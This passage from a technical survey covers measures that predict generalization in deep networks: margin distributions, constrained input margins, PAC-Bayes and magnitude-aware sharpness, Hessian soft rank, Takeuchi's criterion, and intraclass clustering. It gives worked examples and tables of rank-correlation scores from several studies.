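The output margin alone predicted generalization poorly, with a Psi of 0.121. Another approach measures each image's distance from the decision boundary, either in pixel space or in a hidden layer's activation space. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) presented a predictor based on such distances a year before the large sweep.

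Finding the nearest point on a curved boundary exactly is impractical, so they used a straight-line approximation. If *f*ᵢ is the score of the correct label and *f*ⱼ the highest other score,

distance ≈ (*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ) / |gradient of *f*ᵢ − gradient of *f*ⱼ|

If the correct label's score leads by 6 and that lead shrinks by at most 3 per unit of movement, the decision boundary is about 2 units away. For a hidden layer, the gradients are taken with respect to that layer's activations, and the later layers act as the classifier.

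Rescaling adjacent layers changes these distances. In the tiny network, multiplying the first layer by 10 puts the hidden activations ten times further apart and ten times further from the boundary. The 2018 method therefore divides each distance by the square root of the layer's total variance, which is the sum of each activation's variance across the training images. This square root also grows tenfold, so the ratio stays the same.

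The method summarizes the distances at each layer by five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and an upper and a lower limit for the spread. With the input and three hidden layers, that makes 20 numbers per network. A linear regression on their logarithms then predicts the gap:

predicted gap = *a*₁ log θ₁ + *a*₂ log θ₂ + … + *a*₂₀ log θ₂₀ + *b*

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the known gaps of 90% of the networks in a set and tested them on the other 10%, repeating this until each network had been held out once. The table shows R² on the held-out networks, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average gap.

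| Predictor | 216 convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 ResNets, CIFAR-10 | 324 ResNets, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized distances, four layers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| The same without normalization | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Normalized distances, best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Output margins divided by spectral complexity | 0.70 | not tested | not tested |

Normalization helped a little in every set. Using several layers made a large difference only for the ResNets on CIFAR-10.

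A smaller experiment in *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) also supported using the whole distribution of margins. Across 100 convolutional networks that differed only in the scale of their initial weights, the area under the curve of sorted, normalized output margins tracked test error. The experiment doesn't show whether this relationship holds when other hyperparameters, such as learning rate or depth, vary.

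### The objection about training error

In a 2019 study, Jiang and colleagues criticized the 2018 experiment because the networks in each set had the same depth, the predictor's coefficients had to be learned from other networks, and training error could vary widely. The two studies share several authors.

On CIFAR-100, no network in the 2018 study exceeded 73% test accuracy, yet some had generalization gaps of about one percentage point, so their training accuracy was at most about 74%. The study had deliberately created small gaps by applying weight decay strong enough to prevent a good fit. A regression could therefore predict the gap well partly by separating out the networks that had failed to fit, and the main baselines did not include training accuracy.

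*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) repeated the test on the 550 networks from the 2020 public competition, which are divided into eight sets and all have at least 99% training accuracy. The regression using only hidden layers had a held-out R² above 0.93 in three sets and 0.69 in a fourth. In the other four, R² was between −0.85 and 0.24, where a negative value means that guessing the average would have been more accurate.

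Some of these failures came from overfitting in the regression, since one set had only 21 networks to fit 16 coefficients. When Mouton kept just two of the five numbers per layer, R² in the four weak sets rose to between 0.30 and 0.67. The two lowest values came from sets whose test accuracies spanned only seven and three percentage points, which leaves little variation to predict. Differences in training error therefore can't explain all of the 2018 result, but the method is less dependable than that result suggested.

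Mouton also ranked networks by their mean normalized distance, with no regression. The ranking's average tau with test accuracy depended on the layer, at 0.51 for the first hidden layer, 0.42 for the mean of all layers and 0.35 for the last. The first layer's score for a single hyperparameter also varied between sets, from −0.53 to 0.96 for dropout and from 0 to 1 for weight decay.

Dividing by the total variance removes the effect of rescaling, but it may not make layers of different widths comparable. In another experiment, Mouton trained MNIST networks with one hidden layer, and their normalized hidden margins shrank as the networks got wider. Without normalization, the decline mostly disappeared.

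### Input margins in directions that matter

Measuring margins in pixel space avoids this problem, because every network in a set receives the same images. But ordinary input margins predict generalization poorly. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) reports an average tau of only 0.24 between mean input margin and test accuracy on the competition networks. A more precise, iterative search for the boundary did no better than the linear approximation.

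They say this happens because the nearest boundary often lies in an irrelevant direction. For instance, the border pixels of MNIST digits are black in every training image. Brightening them may change a network's answer, but no real test image will have bright border pixels.

They therefore allowed an image to move only along the few directions in which the training images vary most, called principal components. If **P** is a matrix with these directions as its rows, the constrained margin is approximately

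distance ≈ (*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ) / |(gradient of *f*ᵢ − gradient of *f*ⱼ)**P**ᵀ|

Suppose the correct label leads by 6, and its lead shrinks by 3 for each unit moved in an irrelevant direction but by only 0.3 for each unit moved along the main component. The ordinary margin is then about 2, and the constrained margin is 20. The full method repeats the calculation in small steps until it reaches the boundary, and averages the result over up to 5,000 training images. It uses three to eight components, depending on the dataset.

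The table gives tau between the mean margin and test accuracy, so a positive value means wider margins went with better generalization. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10.

| Networks and dataset | Input margin | Hidden margin, first layer | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Network-in-Network, SVHN | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Convolutional with batch normalization, CINIC-10 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
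| Convolutional without batch normalization, CINIC-10 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Network-in-Network, Oxford Flowers | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Network-in-Network, Oxford Pets | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| VGG-like, Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| **Average** | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Mouton and colleagues developed the method on the first four sets and kept the last four for testing. Its average tau was 0.64 on the first group and 0.68 on the second, so there is no sign that they tuned it too closely to the development sets. By contrast, the score of the competition's winning entry fell by 41% on the test sets.

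The choice of directions also mattered in the way the explanation predicts. On the VGG-like CIFAR-10 networks, later groups of ten components gave progressively worse rankings and eventually negative correlations. The CINIC-10 networks without batch normalization were an exception. Adding components improved their ranking, but tau reached only 0.4 with 270 components.

Constrained margins are less reliable for comparing networks of different depths. Among the VGG-like CIFAR-10 networks, margin was clearly related to accuracy both in networks with two convolutional layers and in those with six, but the relationship differed between the two groups, so the same margin could correspond to different accuracies. Mouton and colleagues saw this to some degree in five of the eight sets, and suggest that shallow networks model the input space differently from deep ones.

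## The view that flat solutions generalize

Flatness depends on how precisely a network's weights need to be set, unlike the norm, which depends on their size. A solution is sharp rather than flat if slight changes to the weights raise the training loss steeply.

The simplest argument for flatness is that the test loss has much the same shape as the training loss but a slightly shifted minimum, and this shift raises the test loss more when the minimum is sharp. Suppose a network has one weight *w* and a training loss of *hw*²/2, where *h* is the curvature, and the test loss has the same shape but its minimum is at *w* = 0.1. At the training minimum, *w* = 0, the test loss is *h* × 0.1²/2 above its own minimum, which is 0.005 for a curvature of 1 and 0.5 for a curvature of 100. The argument assumes that sharp and flat minima shift by the same distance, which may not be true.

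### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory turns this intuition into a guarantee. It covers a whole distribution of networks instead of a single one. Before seeing the training images, one chooses a distribution *P* over possible weights, called the prior. After training, one chooses a second distribution *Q*, called the posterior, which may depend on the images. In the version that Jiang and colleagues used, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of *m* training images,

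average true error under *Q* ≤ average training error under *Q* + √[(KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(*m*/δ)) / 2(*m* − 1)]

The first term on the right is the training error of networks drawn at random from *Q*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much *Q* differs from *P*, and is zero when they are the same. The term ln(*m*/δ) increases with the confidence required, but is only about 15 for 50,000 images and a δ of 0.01. Dividing by 2(*m* − 1) makes the bound tighter as the training set grows.

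Flatness enters through the choice of *Q*. Let *Q* be the trained weights **w** plus independent random noise with standard deviation σ on every weight, and let *P* be the same noise around the initial weights **w**₀. Then

KL(*Q*‖*P*) = |**w** − **w**₀|² / 2σ²

More noise lowers this term but tends to raise the training error, and a flat solution can take more noise before its error rises. For example, suppose two networks have each moved a distance of 20 from their initial weights, and it takes noise of 0.1 to raise the first network's training error to 10% and noise of 0.2 to raise the second's to the same level. Their KL terms are then 20,000 and 5,000, and with 50,000 images, the bounds on their true error are about 55% and 32%. The guarantee applies to the noisy networks on average, not directly to the trained network without noise.

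### Average and worst-case sharpness

Noise tests how a network responds to typical changes in its weights. One can also look for the most harmful change. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, give definitions that amount to the following, where *L* is the training loss and **u** a change to the weights:

- average sharpness = average of *L*(**w** + **u**) − *L*(**w**) over random changes with standard deviation ρ
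- worst-case sharpness = largest value of *L*(**w** + **u**) − *L*(**w**) over all changes of size at most ρ

At a minimum of the loss, average and worst-case sharpness are both closely related to the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. For small ρ, average sharpness is ρ²/2 times the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. If the size of a change is measured by its length, worst-case sharpness is ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue. The two measures can rank solutions differently. For example, a solution with curvatures of 100 and 1 has a smaller trace than one with curvatures of 60 and 60, but its largest eigenvalue is higher.

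Jiang and colleagues reversed the procedure by fixing the damage and searching for the size of change that causes it. They took σ to be the largest noise that keeps the average training error at or below 10%. For the worst case, they took α to be the largest limit on the change to each weight such that no change within the limit pushes the error above 10%. This makes the first term of the bound nearly the same for every network, so the ranking depends on the second. With *k* weights and distances measured from zero, their two measures are

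- PAC-Bayes measure = |**w**|² / 4σ² + constant
- worst-case measure = |**w**|² ln(2*k*) / 4α² + constant

They found σ by bisection. The search tries the midpoint of an interval, adds noise of that size several times, and estimates the resulting accuracy on random batches of training images. If accuracy falls by more than ten percentage points, the midpoint becomes the new upper end of the interval. Otherwise, it becomes the new lower end.

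The search for α uses gradient ascent instead of random noise. It changes the weights step by step to raise the cross-entropy and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. The search starts from slightly displaced weights because the gradient at a well-trained solution is almost zero. Gradient ascent may miss the most harmful change, so the resulting α is approximate.

The magnitude-aware versions change each weight in proportion to its size. The worst-case limit for weight *w*ᵢ becomes α′|*w*ᵢ|, so with an α′ of 0.1, a weight of 0.5 can change by at most 0.05 and a weight of 0.01 by at most 0.001. If α′ is below 1, no weight can change sign. The measures are 1/α′² for the worst case and 1/σ′² for random noise.

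### Batch size and the rescaling objection

Keskar and colleagues attributed the worse generalization of large-batch training to sharp minima. Their measure of sharpness roughly accounts for the size of the weights. They suggested that the noise from small batches drives training out of sharp minima.

*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) found the same pattern in a DenseNet, a convolutional network with many shortcut connections, trained on CIFAR-100. Without regularization, larger batches gave a larger top eigenvalue. But the regularized networks tended to have even larger eigenvalues, and they generalized better. In this experiment, sharpness tracked the effect of batch size on generalization but not the effect of regularization.

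Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make any minimum as sharp as one likes without changing the function the network computes. In the tiny network described earlier, the first hidden unit multiplies its input by 5 and the output layer multiplies the result by 3, for a product of 15. Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the product to 15.5. Rescaling the weights to 50 and 0.3 keeps the product at 15, but adding 0.1 to the second weight now raises it to 20. The output is then ten times as sensitive to that weight, and the curvature in that weight's direction is typically 100 times as large.

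Magnitude-aware sharpness avoids the problem. Raising the second weight by 10% brings the total to 16.5 in both versions of the network. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that magnitude-aware sharpness stays the same whenever multiplying each weight by its own factor leaves the function unchanged. The rescaling multiplies the permitted change to each weight by the same factor as the weight, so the permitted changes produce the same set of functions as before, and the largest rise in loss is the same.

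Multiplying all the output scores by a constant changes the cross-entropy but not the predicted labels, so one ambiguity remains. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also tested a version that divides each image's scores by their standard deviation. Jiang and colleagues mostly avoided the issue by basing their threshold on error instead of loss.

In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) answer Dinh and colleagues differently, by pointing out that rescaling changes the length of the weights, and with it the weight-decay penalty, without changing the predictions. The rescaled network is therefore no longer at a minimum of the training loss when that penalty is included.

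*The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) restates the objection for both the trace and the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which could in principle take any value without affecting generalization. Raw flatness is therefore not required for generalizing well. Sharpness might still rank the networks that training produces by how well they generalize, since training does not normally multiply one layer's weights by a thousand and divide the next layer's by the same amount.

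### Scores in the controlled sweep

The table gives results for the CIFAR-10 sweep by Jiang and colleagues. A positive score means sharper networks tended to have larger gaps.

| | Worst-case | PAC-Bayes | Magnitude-aware worst-case | Magnitude-aware average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.490 |
| Dropout | −0.359 | −0.076 | 0.148 | −0.215 |
| Learning rate | 0.716 | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.505 |
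| Depth | 0.816 | 0.546 | 0.824 | 0.896 |
| Optimizer | 0.297 | 0.341 | 0.297 | 0.186 |
| Weight decay | 0.591 | 0.564 | 0.741 | 0.147 |
| Width | 0.185 | −0.086 | 0.269 | 0.195 |
| **Tau** | 0.400 | 0.293 | 0.484 | 0.365 |
| **Psi** | 0.398 | 0.360 | 0.516 | 0.315 |

Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness was the best measure in the study. It ordered about 74% of all pairs correctly, and about 76% of those that differed in one hyperparameter. Its Psi is slightly higher than that of the oracle with two percentage points of noise (0.487), but its tau is far below the oracle's 0.714. The oracle is more accurate on pairs that differ in several settings than on pairs that differ in one, but sharpness apparently is not. The measure's conditional mutual information score was 0.054, about the same as an oracle with five points of noise.

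The main weakness of sharpness is in predicting the effect of dropout. Its score of 0.148 means that it ordered only 57% of the dropout pairs correctly, while the simple rule that more dropout gives a smaller gap was right for 98%. The plain worst-case measure did worse, at −0.359. Networks with more dropout also have larger weight norms, but that doesn't explain the failure, because the score is still −0.326 without the norm in the formula.

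Sharpness predicted generalization about as well as the usual rules of thumb for learning rate, weight decay and batch size, so measuring it would have told someone who knew these settings little more. Its advantage is that it needs no information about the settings and puts all of them on a single scale.

The useful part of these measures is the network's sensitivity to changes in its weights, and the rest of the theory behind the bounds contributes little to the rankings. Removing the norm from the worst-case measure raises its Psi slightly, from 0.398 to 0.406, and removing it from the PAC-Bayes measure lowers Psi only from 0.360 to 0.346. Measuring the distance from the initial weights, as in the bound above, gives much lower values of 0.248 and 0.066, respectively. Jiang and colleagues also derived a full bound from magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness, and its Psi was −0.059. Its scores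 for depth and width, −0.909 and −0.171, are identical to those of the parameter count, probably because the bound adds up a term for every weight.

Jiang and colleagues got similar results for magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness when they repeated the sweep. Psi averaged 0.512 over five runs on CIFAR-10 and was 0.517 on SVHN. But it fell to 0.256, below the path norm's 0.345, when they stopped training at a cross-entropy of 0.1 instead of 0.01. The noisy oracle scored almost the same at both stopping points, so the generalization gaps had not become harder to rank. Sharpness may therefore predict generalization well only in networks that fit the training set very closely.

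### Gradient noise and training speed

Jiang and colleagues also tested measures based on how training proceeds. One is the variance of the gradient across training images, which is high when different images would change the weights in different directions. They regard low variance at the end of training as a kind of flatness. Measured at that point, the variance had a tau of 0.311 and a Psi of 0.292, with a positive score for all seven hyperparameters. Measured after the first pass through the training set, it had a Psi of only 0.098.

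The scores for gradient variance are less stable than those for sharpness. Over five runs, the Psi of the final gradient variance averaged 0.221, and on SVHN it was 0.131. However, computing the variance requires only gradients, with no search over perturbed weights.

Networks that trained more slowly tended to have smaller generalization gaps in this sweep. The number of steps needed to reach a cross-entropy of 0.1 had a tau of −0.264 and a Psi of −0.279. This is surprising because some theory suggests that faster training should improve generalization by giving networks less opportunity to adapt to individual examples. The number of further steps needed to go from 0.1 to 0.01 was almost unrelated to the gap, with a Psi of −0.016.

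The hyperparameter settings could explain most of this. Dropout slows training and reduces the gap, and its score is −0.861. Smaller batches also usually need more steps, because each step uses fewer images. The score for batch size is −0.664, close in magnitude to the 0.652 for the rule that smaller batches generalize better. The step count may therefore add little to predictions of the gap once the batch size and dropout probability are known.

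### Does sharpness follow the learning rate?

Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for sharpness. In their experiments, sharpness was related more to training settings such as the learning rate than to generalization.

Earlier work gives a clear reason to expect a link between sharpness and learning rate. It describes full-batch training runs in which the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, settles at a value inversely proportional to the learning rate. If that value is the stability limit, 2 divided by the learning rate, it is about 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 200 at 0.01. Predicting that flatter networks generalize better would then amount to favoring higher learning rates, so the ranking would be correct when those rates generalized better and reversed when they generalized worse.

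Andriushchenko and colleagues' most direct challenge to the earlier results uses 56 of the vision transformers that Steiner and colleagues trained on ImageNet, which share one architecture but differ in augmentation and regularization. They computed magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness on groups of 256 training images, allowing each weight to change by 0.2%. The rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, with or without normalized scores. They also fine-tuned two pretrained transformers, CLIP on ImageNet and the language model BERT on a text task. In several cases, sharper networks made fewer errors on data that differed from the training data.

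These results only partly conflict with the earlier sweep. The transformers differ from one another largely in augmentation, which Jiang and colleagues left out, and in dropout, for which their best sharpness measure was already a weak predictor. The transformers also may not fit the training set equally well, and the comparison uses test error instead of the generalization gap. Still, sharpness failed to predict test error even among networks with the same architecture, where prediction should have been easier. It is therefore unsafe to assume that flatter networks generalize better when the regularizers vary.

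The learning rate can't explain all of sharpness's success in the earlier sweep either, because sharpness scored 0.824 for depth among networks with the same learning rate. The scores for weight decay and batch size are weaker independent evidence, since changing either one acts partly like changing the learning rate.

*On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2022) examines how changes in training affect the largest eigenvalue and generalization. Two of these changes are a higher learning rate and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low even after a harmful small change to the weights. According to a summary in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026), both lowered the eigenvalue, but their benefit for generalization vanished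 at larger batch sizes. Batch normalization improved generalization without consistently lowering the eigenvalue.

This is closer to a causal test than a correlation across a sweep is, and it is evidence against the idea that lowering the largest eigenvalue is enough to improve generalization. It doesn't directly test Jiang and colleagues' best measure, because the raw eigenvalue isn't adjusted for the size of the weights. Kaur and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the correlation between the eigenvalue and generalization broke down after a switch from SGD to Adam.

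The top eigenvalue can also be a poor guide to when to stop training. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* describes a network, trained on CINIC-10 and tested on CIFAR, whose top eigenvalue was lowest after 1,000 epochs. Its accuracy was then 55.4%, down from 56.9% after 300 epochs.

### Counting curved directions

Shoham and colleagues argue that flatness is still useful, but that the trace and the largest eigenvalue are the wrong summaries of the Hessian. They propose its soft rank:

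soft rank = sum over all eigenvalues *h*ᵢ of *h*ᵢ / (*h*ᵢ + λ)

Here λ is the strength of weight decay. A direction counts as almost 1 if its curvature is far above λ, and as almost 0 if far below. With a λ of 0.01 and curvatures of 100, 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, the soft rank is about 2.5. Doubling the largest curvature nearly doubles the trace but barely changes the soft rank. The soft rank is therefore roughly the number of directions in weight space that the training data determine more strongly than weight decay does.

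Under certain conditions, the expected gap in loss approaches the soft rank divided by the number of training images. A soft rank of 500 with 10,000 images would give a gap of 0.05. The main condition is that the network is calibrated. For example, when it gives images a 70% probability of being cats, 70% of them are cats. The soft rank is also less vulnerable to the rescaling objection, because as λ approaches zero, it approaches the ordinary rank of the Hessian, which rescaling can't change.

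In the experiments, the soft rank had a tau of 0.84 with the gap in loss, compared with 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue. The experiments used the Fisher information, a related matrix, to approximate the Hessian. Even a version of the soft rank that ignored all interactions between weights had a tau of 0.68.

The experiment's design makes its high score hard to compare with the score for sharpness in the larger sweep. Shoham and colleagues trained three small architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN images reduced to 7 by 7 grey pixels, because the full matrices would otherwise have been too large. They pooled networks trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 images, with weight decay varying by a factor of ten million. Larger training sets usually give smaller generalization gaps, and extreme weight decay can stop a network from learning at all, leaving a gap near zero.

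Since the formula includes weight decay, such networks would almost automatically have a low soft rank. The comparison does not test weight decay or training-set size as a measure on its own, so it is unclear how much the curvature adds. A score like Psi, which holds the other settings fixed, would help answer this. Shoham and colleagues also found that the soft rank became less predictive as overfitting increased, which is a concern for sweeps that keep only networks with nearly perfect training accuracy.

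### Takeuchi's criterion

An older formula from statistics, Takeuchi's information criterion, combines curvature with gradient noise. The case of one weight shows why both matter. Suppose the true loss is *hw*²/2, with its minimum at *w* = 0. The training set is only a sample, so the training loss usually has some slope *g* at that point, and its minimum is at −*g*/*h* instead. There, the true loss is *g*²/2*h* above its minimum, and the training loss is *g*²/2*h* below its value at zero. The gap between them is on average *g*²/*h*. If the gradients of individual images have variance *c* at *w* = 0, the slope averaged over *n* images has variance *c*/*n*, which gives

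expected gap in loss = *c* / *nh*

For many weights, this becomes

expected gap in loss ≈ trace(**H**⁻¹**C**) / *n*

where **H** is the Hessian and **C** the corresponding matrix for the gradients. For a fixed amount of gradient noise, a sharper minimum has a smaller gap, the opposite of what the simplest argument for flatness predicts. That argument assumed that every minimum shifts by the same distance, but here the shift is *g*/*h*, so a sharp minimum moves less. If the network's probabilities are exactly right, **C** equals **H** and the formula reduces to the number of weights divided by *n*, whatever the curvature.

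Naganuma and colleagues tested the criterion on more than 5,000 networks, covering 15 combinations of architecture and dataset. An exact calculation for their ResNet-8 would have needed about 200 terabytes of memory, so for the larger networks they used approximations, such as trace(**C**) divided by the trace of the Fisher information. The table gives the rank correlation between this ratio and the gap in loss for some of the combinations.

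| Network and dataset | Weights per training image | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, shrunken MNIST | 0.09 | −0.313 |
| Three layers, shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | −0.440 |
| Six layers, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.708 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.766 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.855 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.725 |

The pattern fits their theory, which applies to networks so wide that the weights hardly move during training and the output changes almost linearly with those weights. The exact criterion also failed for the three-layer network, with a tau of −0.427, so approximation did not cause the failure. For the larger networks, neither the trace of the Hessian nor the trace of the gradient matrix correlated with the gap on its own.

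These correlations are higher than those for sharpness in the sweep by Jiang and colleagues, but the test was easier. Each correlation covers a single architecture trained without batch normalization or augmentation. Training also ran for a fixed number of epochs, with learning rates as low as 0.000001 in the ResNet-8 search, so some networks may have had small generalization gaps because they had barely learned anything.

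Naganuma and colleagues also estimated the criterion from validation images. A network that makes confident mistakes on those images has large gradients on them, and the same kind of mistake raises its test loss. Some of the correlation therefore arises because this version of the criterion, which requires held-out data, comes close to measuring the gap directly.

Using training images instead would not solve the problem for networks that fit them closely. Shoham and colleagues prove that if a network gives every correct training label a probability of at least 99%, the ratio of its squared error to its uncertainty is at most 0.02. This ratio closely follows the one that Naganuma and colleagues used, so theirs also shrinks towards zero on the training set while the network becomes overconfident on new images.

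The criterion may still be useful for choosing hyperparameters when validation images are available. In a search over settings for ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, Naganuma and colleagues used it to decide which runs to stop early, and it kept the best run. Stopping runs by their validation loss eliminated the best two and kept the third-best. However, that was a single search. The much broader study by Nakai and colleagues, which shares an author with Naganuma's, found that measures based on information criteria often had negligible predictive power when the test images came from the same source as the training images.

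## The view that internal representations predict generalization

Representations are the activations that images produce in a network's layers, so measures based on them depend on how the network processes actual images, whereas norms and sharpness are properties of the weights. Representation measures that are ratios do not change when a whole layer is rescaled.

Two versions of this view seem to conflict. In one, a network should generalize well if images of the same class have similar representations. In the other, it should generalize well if its representations separate different groups of images within a class.

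### Compact, well-separated classes

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, drew on research into human vision, which recognizes an object consistently under natural variation. They reasoned that if a layer represents all trucks alike and everything else differently, the later layers will probably treat trucks alike too. To measure this, they used the Davies-Bouldin index, an older statistic for judging clusters. For classes *i* and *j*, with **a** the representation of an image and **μ**ᵢ the average representation of class *i*,

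scatter *S*ᵢ = √(average of |**a** − **μ**ᵢ|² over the images of class *i*)

separation *M*ᵢⱼ = |**μ**ᵢ − **μ**ⱼ|

index = average over classes *i* of [largest value of (*S*ᵢ + *S*ⱼ) / *M*ᵢⱼ over the other classes *j*]

Suppose cats and trucks each have a scatter of 1 and dogs have a scatter of 2. The centres of cats and dogs are 4 apart, and the centre of trucks is 10 from both. The largest ratio is (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75 for cats and for dogs, and (1 + 2)/10 = 0.3 for trucks. The index is the mean of these three values, 0.6. A lower index means tighter, better separated classes and should correspond to a smaller generalization gap. Natekar and Sharma usually got better results by averaging each class's ratios instead of taking the largest, which gives an index of 0.42 here.

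The result depends heavily on the layer. On CIFAR-10 networks from the 2020 competition, the index had a conditional mutual information score of 1.76 out of 100 in the first layer and 25.22 in the third-from-last. This makes sense if early layers respond mostly to edges and simple shapes, which many classes share. Natekar and Sharma also warned that the last hidden layer may appear to separate classes well whether or not the network generalizes. Yet they recommended the first layer for comparing networks of unknown architecture. That is hard to reconcile with their explanation, since the first layer barely separates classes.

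### Blending images of the same class

Their other main measure tests whether a network still recognizes a blend of two training images with the same label. Mixup, the training method it adapts, blends images of any classes. The same-class version keeps the shared label and computes

blend = λ × image 1 + (1 − λ) × image 2

measure = sum over classes of the share of blends that the network labels wrongly

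Setting λ to 0.5 blends two truck photographs equally, and the network should still classify the result as "truck". One can also blend the activations in a hidden layer, but blending pixels predicted generalization best.

Altering single images, as in augmentation, would be simpler, but the result would depend on which alterations were used in training, and someone comparing finished networks may not know that. Networks that never trained on blends across classes tend to do badly on them, however well they generalize. Same-class blends can also reveal memorized mistakes. If an image of a truck is labeled "cat" in the training set, the network may have learned it as an isolated exception, and will probably misclassify a blend of that image with one of a real cat.

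Natekar and Sharma won the competition by multiplying the index by the blending error. Both take little compute, since about 1% of the training images gave reasonable estimates.

### Groups within a class

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer started from the observation that a class usually contains several groups of similar images. In CIFAR-100, the 100 classes form 20 superclasses of five. Flowers, for example, are made up of orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. They trained networks on the 20 superclass labels alone and then tested whether the networks still told the subclasses apart. They called this ability intraclass clustering and measured it in four ways:

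- Selectivity = (mean response to a subclass − mean response to the rest of its superclass) / (sum of the two standard deviations), for a single neuron.
- Silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / (larger of *a* and *b*), where *a* is an image's average distance to its own subclass in a layer and *b* its average distance to the nearest other subclass.
- Neuron spread = standard deviation of a neuron's responses within a class / standard deviation over the whole training set.
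- Layer spread = the same ratio for the distances between pairs of images in a layer.

A neuron here is a whole channel of a convolutional layer, and its response to an image is the channel's highest value. The neuron measures average the 30 highest values in the network for each class or subclass. The layer measures average the five highest layer values in the ResNets and use the single highest in VGG. Selectivity and silhouette require subclass labels, but the two spread measures can be used on ordinary datasets without them.

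Neuron spread is the simplest measure. It is the standard deviation of a neuron's responses to images of one class, divided by the standard deviation of its responses to all images. A ratio above 1 means that the neuron's responses vary more within that class than across images in general. For example, if a neuron responds to four truck images with 3, 3, −3 and −3, and to sixteen images of other classes with 1 for half and −1 for the rest, its responses split the trucks into two groups. The standard deviation is 3 for the trucks and 1.61 for all twenty images, so the ratio is 1.86. If its responses to the trucks were 2, 3, 3 and 4 instead, the standard deviations would be 0.71 and 1.53, and the ratio would be 0.46. One neuron in the study had a ratio of 2.47.

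### Scores for the eight hyperparameters

The table gives the scores for the ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 superclasses, from the set of 192 hyperparameter combinations described earlier. A positive score means that more intraclass clustering, or less sharpness, went with better generalization. The last row is the average, Psi.

| | Selectivity | Silhouette | Neuron spread | Layer spread | Average sharpness | Average, adjusted | Worst-case sharpness | Worst-case, adjusted |
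|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Batch size | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Optimizer | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Dropout | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.58 | 0.42 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
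| Width | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Depth | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.72 | −0.09 | 0.34 |
| **Psi** | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

All four sharpness measures are magnitude-aware. The adjusted versions change only the convolutional weights and compute batch normalization statistics from each batch instead of using stored ones.

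The representation measures lead by a wide margin overall, but most of the lead comes from dropout and augmentation. Across the other six rows of the table, the best representation measure, neuron spread, averages about 0.67, and the best sharpness measure averages about 0.60. Each score is based on only 48 to 144 pairs of networks, so this difference could be due to chance.

The other two sets show a similar pattern. They have no subclass labels, so only the spread measures apply. The table compares the spread measures with the sharpness measure that had the highest Psi in each set. The bottom row is calculated from the published scores.

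| | ResNets, CIFAR-100: neuron spread | Layer spread | Best sharpness | VGG, CIFAR-10: neuron spread | Layer spread | Best sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Batch size | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weight decay | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Optimizer | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Dropout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
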